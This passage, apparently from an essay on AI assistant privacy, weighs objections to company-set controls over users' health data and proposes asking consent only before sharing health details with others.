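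Privacy advocates object that these controls depend on the companies' goodwill. Crawford complains that each company sets its own rules for collecting, using and sharing health data. The changes OpenAI made to its health feature within nine months support his complaint. Most of the controls also require users to predict a problem. The tenant would have to open a project before discussing the debt, or realise in November that a letter about heating needed a temporary chat.

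Both objections are strongest against a single rule for everything. An assistant could consider a user's allergy without asking when it suggests dinner to them, but ask before including any health detail in a message to someone else. That would add few prompts, and they would appear where a mistake is hardest to undo. OpenAI could help show whether people want this by publishing how often users refused when ChatGPT asked to use their medical records, and what those users were doing at the time.
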